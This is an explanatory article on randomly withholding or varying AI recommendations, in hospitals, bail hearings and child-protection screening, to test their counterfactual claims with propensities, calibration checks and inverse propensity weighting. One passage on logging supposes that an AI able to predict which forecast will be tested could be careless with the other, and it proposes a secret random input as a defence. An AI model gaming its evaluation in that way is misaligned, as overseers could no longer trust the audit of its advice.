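# Randomizing AI-recommended decisions to learn what would otherwise have happened

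## Why following an AI's advice hides whether it was right

Hospitals, lenders and courts increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to recommend decisions. These recommendations usually rest on a counterfactual claim about what would have happened had someone made a different decision. For example, advice to telephone a patient is good only if the patient would do worse without the call. An organization can test such claims as in a clinical trial, by withholding or changing the AI's recommendation in a small, randomly selected share of cases and comparing their outcomes with the rest. Some people may then go without help that would have done them good. An organization that simply follows its AI avoids this risk, but it never finds out whether the advice was worth following.

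### A hospital that calls everyone

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI that recommends a follow-up call from a nurse for 50,000 discharged patients a year. The AI predicts that, on average, 20% of them would need readmission without the call and 15% with it. If that is right, the calls reduce readmissions from 10,000 to 7,500. Staff trust the AI, so nurses call all 50,000 patients, and 7,500 are readmitted by the end of the year.

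So the 15% was correct. The hospital can't check the 20%, because every patient got a call. Without the calls, perhaps 20% would have come back, as the AI claimed. Perhaps only 15% would have, and the nurses' calls made no difference, or 13%, and the calls alarmed some people into returning. The hospital's records would look the same in all three cases.

Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes, the results a case would have under each available decision. For a patient who might get a call, Y(1) is the outcome with the call and Y(0) is the outcome without it, where 1 means a readmission and 0 means none. The effect of the call on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever sees both outcomes. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of an online textbook, gives the example of a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on the standard treatment but only one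 after a new operation. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors never learn what the operation would have done. The textbook calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference and credits Donald Rubin's 1974 work and Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

Every study of cause and effect is missing one outcome per person. The hospital's position is worse because the missing outcome is Y(0) for all 50,000 people.

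A related difficulty is that past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, which *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls selective labels. A court learns whether a defendant would have missed the hearing only if the judge released that defendant. Outcomes tend to be missing where their absence most harms an evaluation, as D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls from consulting for a small-loans company. The company knew whether borrowers repaid when its loan officers had made loans the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment outcomes when the officers had refused loans the AI would have made.

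One response is to estimate the missing outcomes. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) compare five ways of handling defendants denied bail in Pennsylvania court data and ask how legally legitimate each would be. Estimates may be the best a court can do with old files, but they are still guesses about Y(0), so checking the AI against them partly means checking one model against another.

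### Why the patients nobody called are a poor comparison

In a real hospital, staff would not follow every recommendation. Suppose they don't call 10,000 patients who seem to be recovering well. These patients are a poor comparison group for those who were called, because staff skipped them for seeming healthier. The invented figures below assume that the AI's claim is exactly true and the call lowers the risk of readmission by five percentage points in both groups.

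| | Patients | Rate if called | Rate if not called | Rate the hospital sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses call | 40,000 | 17.5% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Staff skip | 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 50,000 | 15% | 20% | 16% |

The hospital sees a readmission rate of 17.5% among the patients it called and 10% among those it did not, so calls appear to raise readmissions by 7.5 percentage points. The error is due to confounding, which means that something that influenced the decision (here, how well the patient seemed) also influenced the outcome.

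Comparing success rates can mislead when doctors choose who gets which treatment. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, who tend to do well anyway.

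If the size of the stones was recorded, grouping patients by size makes the comparison fair. Factors that nobody recorded can't be corrected for in this way. For example, a nurse may skip a call because the patient's daughter has moved in to help, and the database has no field for that.

The bias can also run the other way and make the calls look more effective than they are. *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care*, a review, reports a 2016 study of 6,867 discharged patients who received an automated telephone assessment. Of those who answered all five questions, 5.0% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 8.4% of those who did not respond. The call may not explain this difference, because people who answer automated questions may also be more likely to take their tablets, and patients already back in hospital may not be able to answer their home phone.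 *Predicting readmission of heart failure patients using automated follow-up calls* raises both possibilities about a similar gap in its own data, but could not settle the second because it lacked readmission dates.

The other obvious stand-in for Y(0) is last year's readmission rate, from before the AI was introduced. It fails because other things change between the two years as well. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that outcomes may improve because of the season or an unrelated change in clinical practice. Outcomes may also fail to improve even when the model is accurate, if clinicians distrust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

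### How good advice makes a correct forecast look wrong

Unlike the hospital AI, many systems in use only forecast a risk and leave staff to respond. Suppose the hospital AI had only forecast that 20% of these patients would need readmission. Nurses call the patients, 15% are readmitted, and an auditor who compares the forecast with the outcome concludes that the model overstates risk by a third. But the forecast was right about what would have happened without the calls, and the calls lowered the readmission rate.

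Intensive-care doctors call a model a victim of its own success when the treatment it prompts prevents the event it predicted. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a system that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the fall doesn't happen, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Ansari and colleagues measured how large this error can get in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When the model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its apparent sensitivity (the share of real cases it flags) was off by about 40% of the true value, and the apparent share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital that relied on such figures might stop using a model that was saving lives.

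Or it might update the tool on the new data, which can be worse. QRISK3, a British model, predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and a high score can lead a doctor to prescribe statins. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a new version trained on the treated patients would give similar people scores below their true risk, because the patients' recorded outcomes reflect the benefit of the drug.

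Continued accuracy does not show that a forecast is useful either. A model is calibrated when its forecast risks match the actual rates. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is not useful for treatment decisions. If it stays calibrated, either treatment did not change or it changed only where it made no difference. If the hospital's AI had forecast that 20% of patients would come back, and 20% did come back after their calls, the calls would have had no effect.

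A forecast can even be accurate because acting on it caused harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients whose forecast chance of survival is under 10%. The patients die, as forecast, including any whom ECMO would have saved.

### What a random draw changes

Suppose the hospital now has a computer randomly withhold the AI's recommendation, with probability 0.10 for each of the 50,000 patients. This probability is the exploration share, ε. Assuming for simplicity that no recommendation means no call, about 5,000 patients go without a call and 45,000 get one.

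The draw takes no account of age, diagnosis or a nurse's hunch, so a patient bound to come back is exactly as likely to miss the call as one who will recover at home. In the language of potential outcomes, the assignment is independent of Y(0) and Y(1). Write T = 1 for a call, T = 0 for none, Y for the result the hospital actually sees, and E for an average. Then

E[Y | T = 0] = E[Y(0) | T = 0] = E[Y(0)].

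The first step holds because Y(0) is the outcome the hospital sees in a patient it did not call. The second step, that uncalled patients have the same average Y(0) as the whole population, holds only because a random draw decided who got a call. It was false when staff picked the patients to skip, because those patients had an average Y(0) of 10%, against 20% for the whole population. The same reasoning gives E[Y(1)] from the patients who got the call.

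If the AI's claim is true, the hospital should see about 1,000 readmissions among the 5,000 and about 6,750 among the 45,000. If the calls do nothing, it should see about 750 among the 5,000. Chance will shift these counts somewhat, but the draw removes the systematic difference between the groups. Bottou and colleagues stress that this applies to confounders nobody has thought of as well as to known ones.

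Analyzing ordinary records cannot guarantee a correct estimate of what would otherwise have happened. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating the effect of treatment from existing data, without randomization, and using that estimate to correct the model's apparent performance. The correction works well in their simulations, but they acknowledge that it assumes the data include every confounder, which nobody can test.

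The comparison works only if the hospital knows each case's propensity, which is the probability of assigning that case the decision it received. Here the propensity is 0.90 for a patient who got the call and 0.10 for one who did not. The probabilities may differ from patient to patient, as long as the hospital records them and none is 0 or 1.

A trial of nurses' calls shows what happens when that last condition isn't met. Du, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, followed 7,091 patients of Fraser Health, a health authority in British Columbia. Each morning a research assistant used a spreadsheet's random-number function to choose up to 70 patients for a call, depending on how many nurses were free. On days with fewer than 70 eligible patients, everyone went on the list, so the propensity was 1 and there was nobody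 to compare them with. The two groups ended up different. Of the patients allocated a call, 33.8% had left hospital at a weekend, compared with 21.5% of the others.

Even with that flaw, the result is useful. Within 30 days, 6.6% of the call group and 6.7% of the control group were readmitted as inpatients, a much smaller gap than the 5.0% and 8.4% for the automated calls. The two programmes differed, so comparing them does not measure the bias in the earlier figures. The result also does not show that calls cannot prevent readmissions, because nurses completed the call with only 1,752 of the 3,911 patients allocated one. Emergency visits in the first week did fall, from 11.9% of patients to 9.3%.

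Randomization never reveals what would have happened to a particular patient under the other choice, so claims about single cases need separate treatment. If a woman who missed the call is readmitted, nobody can know whether the call would have kept her at home. The averages also don't show whom the call helped or harmed. A fall in readmissions from 20% to 15% could mean that the call prevents five readmissions per hundred patients and causes none, or that it prevents eight and causes three.

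### Exploration, A/B tests and withheld advice

Three practices use random draws in this way, and they answer different questions.

In exploration, a random draw selects a decision other than the one currently thought best, in order to learn. Learning systems do this to improve their own later choices. For instance, a program that places advertisements will occasionally show one it rates second, because it gets click data only on the ads it shows. Such a system may change the probabilities of its choices as it learns, and anyone who wants to use its records to test its claims needs a record of those probabilities.

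An A/B test compares two versions of a system by dividing users between them at random. Bottou and colleagues describe such tests of the system that places advertisements on the Bing search engine, where a couple of months is usually enough to pick the better version. These tests work well for choosing between versions but can be useless for checking a counterfactual claim. If the hospital tested an old AI against a new one and both recommended a call for every patient, it would learn nothing about the 20%.

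Randomized withholding of advice means hiding the AI's output in a random group of cases, often called a hold-out set, so that people decide those cases as they otherwise would. Chislett and colleagues want hold-out sets mainly as clean data for retraining a model, but the same cases can also be used to test its predictions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge deciding on bail saw a risk-scoring formula's recommendation in a randomly selected subset of hearings. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, perhaps partly because it did not change many of them. The judge agreed with the formula only about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation.

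## Choosing what to randomize

The hospital's random draw simplified by assuming that a patient without a recommendation gets no call, but nurses can call patients without an AI prompting them. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in about 70% of the hearings where the judge never saw it. Hiding the advice is therefore a different experiment from withholding the call, and the two can give very different results. An organization can also randomize what the advice says, or which staff have the tool.

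### Four things a draw can decide

| The draw decides | Groups compared | Claim it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether staff see the advice | Cases decided with and without it | Seeing the advice improves outcomes | What a call does for patients whose nurses would decide the same way regardless |
| Which action staff take | Patients called and not called | A call lowers readmissions from 20% to 15% | Whether staff decide better with the AI |
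| What the advice says, or its threshold | Cases decided under two versions | One version leads to better outcomes than the other | Cases that both versions treat alike |
| Which staff or periods have the tool | Wards or months with and without it | Adopting the tool improves results overall | Which decisions made the difference |

Randomizing the action tests the AI's claim most directly, because the two groups provide both averages, E[Y(0)] and E[Y(1)]. It is also the hardest option for staff, who must sometimes do the opposite of what they think best. In many settings, the decision must stay with the person responsible for it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that law and practice ruled out including a group of families for whom an algorithm alone would decide whether a child-protection agency investigated. Even where randomizing the action is allowed, the assigned action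 may not happen. In the Fraser Health trial, nurses completed fewer than half of the randomly assigned calls.

Hiding the advice is easier to arrange because a person still makes every decision. The organization should keep running the AI on cases where its advice is hidden and store the output. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) calls this silent deployment. Without the stored output, nobody can tell how often staff would have agreed with the AI anyway.

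The hospital could randomize a threshold by having the AI recommend a call at a forecast risk of 10% for half the patients and 15% for the other half. The recommendations differ only for patients whose risk is between 10% and 15%, so the comparison is informative only about them. That is enough if the hospital only needs to decide where to set the threshold.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) randomized the content of advice in an online experiment. Each participant made 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants, either with help from one of several recommendation algorithms or with no help. Participants did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are unsure. They made better decisions than unassisted participants or any of the algorithms alone. The algorithm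 that gives the most useful advice may therefore differ from the one that would make the best decisions by itself, so such a trial provides little evidence about whether an AI's claims are true.

The last option is to give the tool to randomly chosen nurses, or to switch it on in randomly chosen months. This suits a hospital that wants to know what would happen if everyone used the AI all the time. Randomizing by patient answers that less well, because a nurse who sees the advice for one patient may apply what she learned to another whose advice is hidden. But a hospital with 50,000 patients may have only 40 nurses making these decisions, and a few unusually good nurses in one group could skew the result.

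### From the effect of advice to the effect of a call

Suppose the hospital's AI still recommends a call for every patient, but a random draw hides the recommendation from the nurses in half the cases. When nurses see the recommendation, they call 90% of patients, and 15.5% of patients are readmitted. When they don't see it, they call 80%, and 16% are readmitted. Showing the recommendation therefore lowers readmissions by 0.5 percentage points.

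The 0.5-point difference is consistent with the five-point effect the AI predicted, because showing the nurse the advice leads to a call for only 10 more of every 100 patients. Of the other 90, 80 would get a call either way and 10 would get none either way. The whole difference must therefore come from the 10 patients who get a call only if the nurse sees the advice. Dividing 0.5 points by 10% gives an effect of 5 points among those patients.

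To write this generally, let Z = 1 if staff see the advice and Z = 0 if they do not, and let D(1) and D(0) be the decisions they would make in each case. The outcome still depends on the decision, so Y(D(1)) is the outcome after a decision made with the advice. Then

E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0))] = P(D(1) ≠ D(0)) × E[Y(D(1)) − Y(D(0)) | D(1) ≠ D(0)].

The effect of showing the advice equals the share of decisions it changes times the average effect of changing those decisions. Economists call this approach, which randomizes a push toward an action instead of the action itself, instrumental variables.

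The calculation needs several assumptions besides the random draw. One is that the advice affects the patient only through the decision to call. That assumption would fail if nurses who had read the AI's warning made longer, more careful calls. Some of the 0.5 points would then come from the 80 patients who were going to get a call anyway, and the estimate of 5 points would be too high. Another assumption is that showing the advice in one case does not change decisions in other cases.

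The hospital also needs to know how many decisions changed, but it sees only the totals of 90% and 80%. McLaughlin and Spiess assume monotonicity, meaning that advice can move people toward the recommended action but never away from it. Suppose instead that the advice prompts 12 extra calls per 100 patients but irritates some nurses into skipping 2 calls they would otherwise have made. If a call lowers the risk by 5 points for each of the 12 patients and by 20 points for each of the other 2, readmissions fall by only 0.2 points. Dividing by the net change of 10% gives an estimated effect of 2 points, although a call would help all 14 patients by at least 5 points.

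Even when every assumption holds, the 5-point estimate covers only the patients whose nurses changed their minds. The effect of a call might be larger or smaller for the 80 obvious cases. Dividing by 10% also makes the margin of error about ten times as large, so a trial that hides advice needs many more cases than one that randomizes the call.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Dane County introduced its risk-scoring formula, the Public Safety Assessment, in 2017, partly out of concern about racial disparities. The assessment uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and of being arrested for a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying, or cash bail.

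The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), something like a coin flip determined whether the judicial officer at a defendant's first hearing got a paper printout of the assessment. The officer was free to ignore it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. The percentages below come from their case counts.

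| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the advice was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the advice was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When the judge did not see the formula's advice, the judge's decision differed from it in about 30% of cases, usually because the formula was harsher. The 5.6-point rise in agreement has a standard error of 2.0, so the true increase could plausibly be from under 2 points to more than 9.

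The overall use of cash bail differed by only 0.4 points, because the advice pushed the judge toward bail for some defendants and toward release for others. That difference badly understates the share of decisions the advice changed. If the advice never pushed the judge away from what it recommended, it changed 5.6% of decisions, which is the rise in the judge's agreement with it.

The assumption that advice works only through the decision may not hold here. In their summary of the final results, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) note that prosecutors and defense lawyers also had access to the assessment whenever the judicial officer did. A defense lawyer might warn a client about a high score, which might change the client's behavior. The advice also covered how closely to supervise defendants after release,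 which could affect their behavior whatever the bail decision.

### Why the algorithm alone is harder to judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues wanted to know whether the advice made the judge more accurate. They count a decision as correct if the judge gave a signature bond to someone who would not then be arrested again, or set cash bail for someone who would have been arrested again if given a signature bond. Court records show the errors where a signature bond was followed by a new arrest, but because of selective labels, they can't show where cash bail was unnecessary.

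The random draw still makes it possible to measure the change in unnecessary bail. Suppose that 75% of defendants in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. In the group without the advice, 58% of defendants get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, compared with 60% in the group with the advice. Unnecessary bail therefore falls from 17% of defendants to 15%. The researchers don't know the real share that would stay out of trouble, but if it were 80%, unnecessary bail would fall from 22% to 20%, which is the same 2 points. The share only has to be equal in both groups, and the draw ensures that, apart from chance.

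Let F(z) be the share of defendants who get unnecessary bail and S(z) the share who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble, with z = 1 if the judge sees the advice and 0 if not. Since F(z) + S(z) is the same in both groups,

F(1) − F(0) = S(0) − S(1).

Court records supply everything on the right-hand side. Adding the change in the visible kind of error gives the change in the judge's total error rate. The trial can therefore show how much the judge's error rate differs with and without advice, subject only to sampling error, but not how often the judge was wrong in either group. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the total or in either kind of error.

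Such a calculation doesn't work for the algorithm alone, because the trial had no group of defendants for whom the algorithm decided. When the judge and the algorithm agree, they are right or wrong together, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. When the algorithm recommends bail and the judge gives a signature bond, the records show who was right. But when the algorithm recommends a signature bond and the judge sets bail, the judge is wrong only if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, which the records don't show.

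Among the hearings where the judge saw the advice, 70 of 948, or 7.4%, were of this kind. The algorithm could be right about all of them, wrong about all of them, or anything in between. Each case could add an error to either of the two error rates, so the difference between the rates could lie anywhere in a range about 15 percentage points wide. Combining the two groups can narrow this range but usually does not reduce it to a single number.

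A range can still be enough to answer some questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest, the judge is the better choice. At lower ratios, the data did not show which was better. The algorithm alone was not shown to be better at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

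The same method can assess an AI that played no part in the trial, since researchers can work out later what it would have recommended. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with the language model Llama 3 and found that it was also harsher than the judge. Today's models are much stronger and might do better.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, with 9,855 cases, and estimates how the algorithm would have done alone instead of giving only a range. Utah judges made this decision from paper files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files. The estimate assumes that the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and the defendant's later behavior. If so, defendants whom the judge released can stand in for defendants with similar files who got cash bail. The random draw does not guarantee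 this assumption, which would be much harder to defend in Dane County, where the judge also saw the defendant and heard from lawyers.

The Utah judges set cash bail more often than the algorithm recommended it. In 52.7% of cases without the advice, they set cash bail although the algorithm's recommendation was release, compared with 46.1% of cases with the advice.

### Why changed decisions did not change outcomes

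In January 2024, Griffin and colleagues reported the final Dane County results, which showed the same modest shift toward the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for the risk of a new arrest, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not. Yet across all scores, 28% of defendants whose assessment was available and 27% of those whose assessment was not were involved in new criminal activity, a difference that chance could easily explain. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

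Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call a best guess. One is that the scores were poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and the other is that bail itself achieves little. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If the advice changes 5.6% of decisions, and 5% of the people affected respond, it alters the outcome in about 0.3% of cases. Some of those changes would cancel out, because the advice moved some defendants toward bail and others away from it. Even a trial many times larger would probably have missed an effect that small.

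The trial is good evidence that giving judges this printout did not help in Dane County. It is much weaker evidence about the forecasts on the printout, since even perfect forecasts of who will be arrested again would achieve little if bail does not prevent the arrests. The measure of accuracy also counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have been arrested again on a signature bond, even if that person would also have been arrested again on bail.

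The county ended randomization four years before the final report. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 3, 2020 the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody, instead of for half of them. This change removed the comparison group.

### A child-protection tool that did change outcomes

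In a trial by Grimon and Mills, hiding a tool did reveal a benefit. In the US county they studied, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. For a random selection of families, the teams could also consult the tool, which gave a score from 1 to 20 for the child's predicted risk of removal into foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 cases, and workers consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where they had it.

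Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction in an earlier version of the paper, so the exact size is somewhat uncertain. The tool did not change the overall share of families investigated, because workers investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health.

The effect of an investigation therefore can't be calculated from the effect of the tool in the way the hospital did, because that would mean dividing the fall in injuries by a change in the investigation rate of roughly zero. Counting how often workers agreed with the tool, as in Dane County, does not help either, because the tool gave a score without recommending an action, and workers with access to it did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool may instead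 have saved workers time looking up a family's history and left them more attention for recent changes. The teams also wrote down follow-up steps for each case, so the tool might have affected how an investigation went as well as who got one.

The trial therefore supports giving workers the tool but does not show that its forecasts were right, or that an investigation would help a typical child. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone. That estimate depends on further assumptions, because the algorithm did not decide any cases by itself.

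In a similar trial in Northampton County, workers did respond to the score in the expected direction. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomized supervisors' access to a risk score across 4,752 referrals. Access led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The placements may explain some of that fall, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

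## Scoring the AI's claims on the randomized cases

Randomizing the action tests an AI's claims most directly. Suppose the hospital does this with an exploration share of 5%, so that 2,500 of its 50,000 patients get no call and the other 47,500 get one.

### From forecast to score

Before the draw, the hospital stores the AI's forecast for every option, here each patient's risk of readmission with and without a call. It should also keep a copy of the data the AI used. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe Microsoft's Decision Service, which randomizes choices such as which news story to show and learns from the results. They warn against storing only a pointer to a database entry, because another program may change the entry later. A hospital that recomputed its forecasts a month afterwards might give the AI a record that already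 mentioned the readmission.

Next, a computer makes the draw. The AI must not be able to predict it, since an AI that knew which of its two forecasts the outcome would test could be careless with the other. The Decision Service generates each random number from an identifier for the case and one for the application, so engineers can reproduce any decision later. An AI that knew this method could work out the draw in advance. The hospital should therefore add a secret number to the inputs and make the draw only after it has stored the forecasts.

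The hospital then logs the decision drawn and its propensity, 0.05 for no call and 0.95 for a call. Staff will sometimes override the draw, for instance by calling a patient who seemed confused at discharge, so the log should also record what they actually did. Editors at MSN, Microsoft's news site, sometimes lock a story in place, and Agarwal and colleagues note that typical systems record only the editors' choice, so the logged propensity belongs to a different decision from the one logged. The hospital should still compare patients by the decision drawn, because staff chose which draws to override. The figures below assume no overrides.

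The hospital measures each patient's outcome at a time fixed beforehand, such as 30 days after discharge. Checking earlier for some patients than for others can bias the comparison. Clicks on clickbait arrive quickly, so a news site that scores stories too soon will favor clickbait. MSN's system waits ten minutes, and the Decision Service can record a default value of zero if no click has arrived by then. That default is riskier in a hospital, where an empty record may mean the patient went to another hospital.

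Finally, the hospital compares the outcomes with the forecasts. Of the 2,500 patients who got no call, 430 are readmitted, a rate of 17.2% against the AI's claimed 20%. If the claim were true, about 500 would have been readmitted, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. Among patients who got a call, 15% are readmitted, as forecast. The call therefore lowers readmissions by 2.2 percentage points instead of the claimed 5. The standard error of that difference is

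√(0.172 × 0.828 / 2,500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 47,500) = 0.0077,

and about twice that gives a 95% margin of 1.5 points either way. The calls probably do help, since the range from 0.7 to 3.7 excludes zero, but it also excludes 5. Calling all 50,000 patients prevents about 1,100 readmissions a year, not 2,500.

### Checking each level of risk

An AI can be right on average while overstating the benefit for some patients and understating it for others. *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two standards. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted effect equal the average actual effect. Moderate calibration requires them to match at every predicted value, so that patients with a predicted effect of 5 points have an average actual effect of 5 points.

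A simple check is to sort patients into bands by the risk the AI forecasts for them if they get no call, then compare forecasts with outcomes in each band. This is fair because, within each band, who gets a call depends only on the draw. In the invented results below, the forecasts for patients who got a call were correct in every band.

| Risk band | Patients not called | Forecast without call | Actual rate without call | Rate with call | Claimed effect | Measured effect |
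|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 8% | 8.0% | 6% | 2 points | 2.0 ± 1.7 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 20% | 17.5% | 15% | 5 points | 2.5 ± 2.4 |
| High | 500 | 44% | 35.0% | 33% | 11 points | 2.0 ± 4.3 |
| All | 2,500 | 20% | 17.2% | 15% | 5 points | 2.2 ± 1.5 |

The AI was right about low-risk patients but badly wrong about high-risk ones. This matters if the hospital can make only 10,000 calls, because the AI's figures suggest giving them all to the high-risk band, where each call would supposedly do more than five times as much good as in the low-risk band. The measured effects don't support that. Sadatsafavi and colleagues note that doctors often treat the patients at highest risk first, without evidence that those patients benefit more.

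The table also shows why checking bands takes more data than checking averages. In the high band, a call might do anything from lowering readmissions by 6 points to raising them by 2. Each band contains only some of the 2,500 patients, and its measured effect is a difference between two rates, each with its own error. With ten bands of 250 uncalled patients each, the margin of error in a band of average risk would be nearly 5 points, as large as the effect the AI claims. If the hospital tested each of the ten bands at the usual 95% level, a perfectly calibrated AI would have about a 40% chance of failing in at least one.

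The choice of bands is also arbitrary and can change the result. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid bands by ranking patients from the smallest predicted effect to the largest and keeping a running total of the gap between measured and predicted benefit. If the AI is calibrated, the total fluctuates randomly around zero. Otherwise, it tends to drift away from zero. In their simulations, which split patients about evenly between treatment and control, this test worked well with 10,000 patients but detected only large errors with 2,500. With 500 it often missed errors, so passing it in a small trial is weak evidence that an AI is calibrated. The hospital's uneven split of 2,500 and 47,500 gives about the same precision as an even split of 9,500 patients.

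Another test of the method used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. A model built from 13,342 patients outside the United States showed no clear miscalibration when tested on 17,168 American patients. A model built from a tenth as many patients was clearly miscalibrated. It exaggerated the differences in benefit between patients, with its highest predictions too high and its lowest too low.

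The two forecasts are worth scoring separately, as well as the effect, because their errors can cancel. If an AI overstates both risks by 3 points, the effect still looks right. Calibration does not measure whether the AI can tell patients apart. An AI that gave every patient a 17.2% risk without a call would be calibrated, but it would not help in deciding whom to call.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, show that a model can predict well for one option and badly for the other. They studied forecasts for people waiting for a liver transplant, and measured how often, of two patients, the model gave the higher risk to the one who died or became too ill for the waiting list sooner. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.749 when predicting what would happen without a transplant and 0.561 with one.

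Keogh and van Geloven had no random draw, so they had to estimate each person's probability of treatment from medical records. In a simulation where the model's forecasts of untreated risk were correct, their method found them well calibrated. The forecasts looked miscalibrated when checked only on people who happened to go untreated. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately broke their method's assumptions, its results were also biased, though usually less than those from checking only untreated people.

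### Estimating a policy nobody has run

The randomized cases can also show how the hospital would do under a different policy, meaning a rule that picks a decision for each patient. Suppose a manager proposes calling only the high-risk band. The hospital has never done this, but for many patients the draw happened to produce the decision the new policy would have made. Inverse propensity weighting uses only those patients and counts each one 1/p times, where p is the propensity of the decision they received:

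V(π) = (1/n) × Σ 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} × Yᵢ / pᵢ

π is the policy, xᵢ is what the hospital knows about patient i, aᵢ is the decision drawn, and Yᵢ is 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. The term 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} is 1 if the decision drawn matched the policy and 0 otherwise.

The new policy is to call nobody in the low and middle bands, so the matching cases there are the 2,000 uncalled patients, 255 of whom were readmitted. Their propensity was 0.05, so each readmission counts 20 times, or 5,100 in all. The policy is to call everyone in the high band, where 3,135 of the 9,500 patients called were readmitted. Each of those readmissions counts 1/0.95 times, or 3,300 in all. The total is 8,400 readmissions among 50,000 patients, or 16.8%, give or take 1.3 points. The hospital expects 15% if it calls everyone and 17.2% if it calls nobody.

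The method works because the weights exactly offset each patient's chance of being included. A patient whose matching decision had a probability of 0.05 has a 1 in 20 chance of entering the sum and counts 20 times if included, so on average every patient counts once. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) points out that the calculation needs only the outcomes and the propensities. It does not require a theory of why patients are readmitted.

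The hospital can use the same records to evaluate many policies, whereas an A/B test needs a new group of patients for each one. Agarwal and colleagues cite a calculation that the data needed for 21 A/B tests would be enough to evaluate a billion policies this way. However, every decision a policy makes must have had some chance of happening when the records were collected, a requirement called full support. If the hospital always called patients over 85, it could not use its records to evaluate a policy of not calling them.

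A system can perform well and still leave records that are useless for this purpose. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) compared learning programs on more than 500 datasets. A program that always took the option it currently estimated to be best, without deliberate exploration, came a close second overall, but its logs were unfit for evaluating other policies later.

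### Using the AI's forecasts without trusting them

The simplest way to evaluate the manager's policy is to average the AI's own forecasts for it, which is called the direct method. This gives 17.8%, which is too high because the AI overstates the risk of middle-band patients who get no call. The direct method has little random error, but any bias in the forecasts also biases the estimate.

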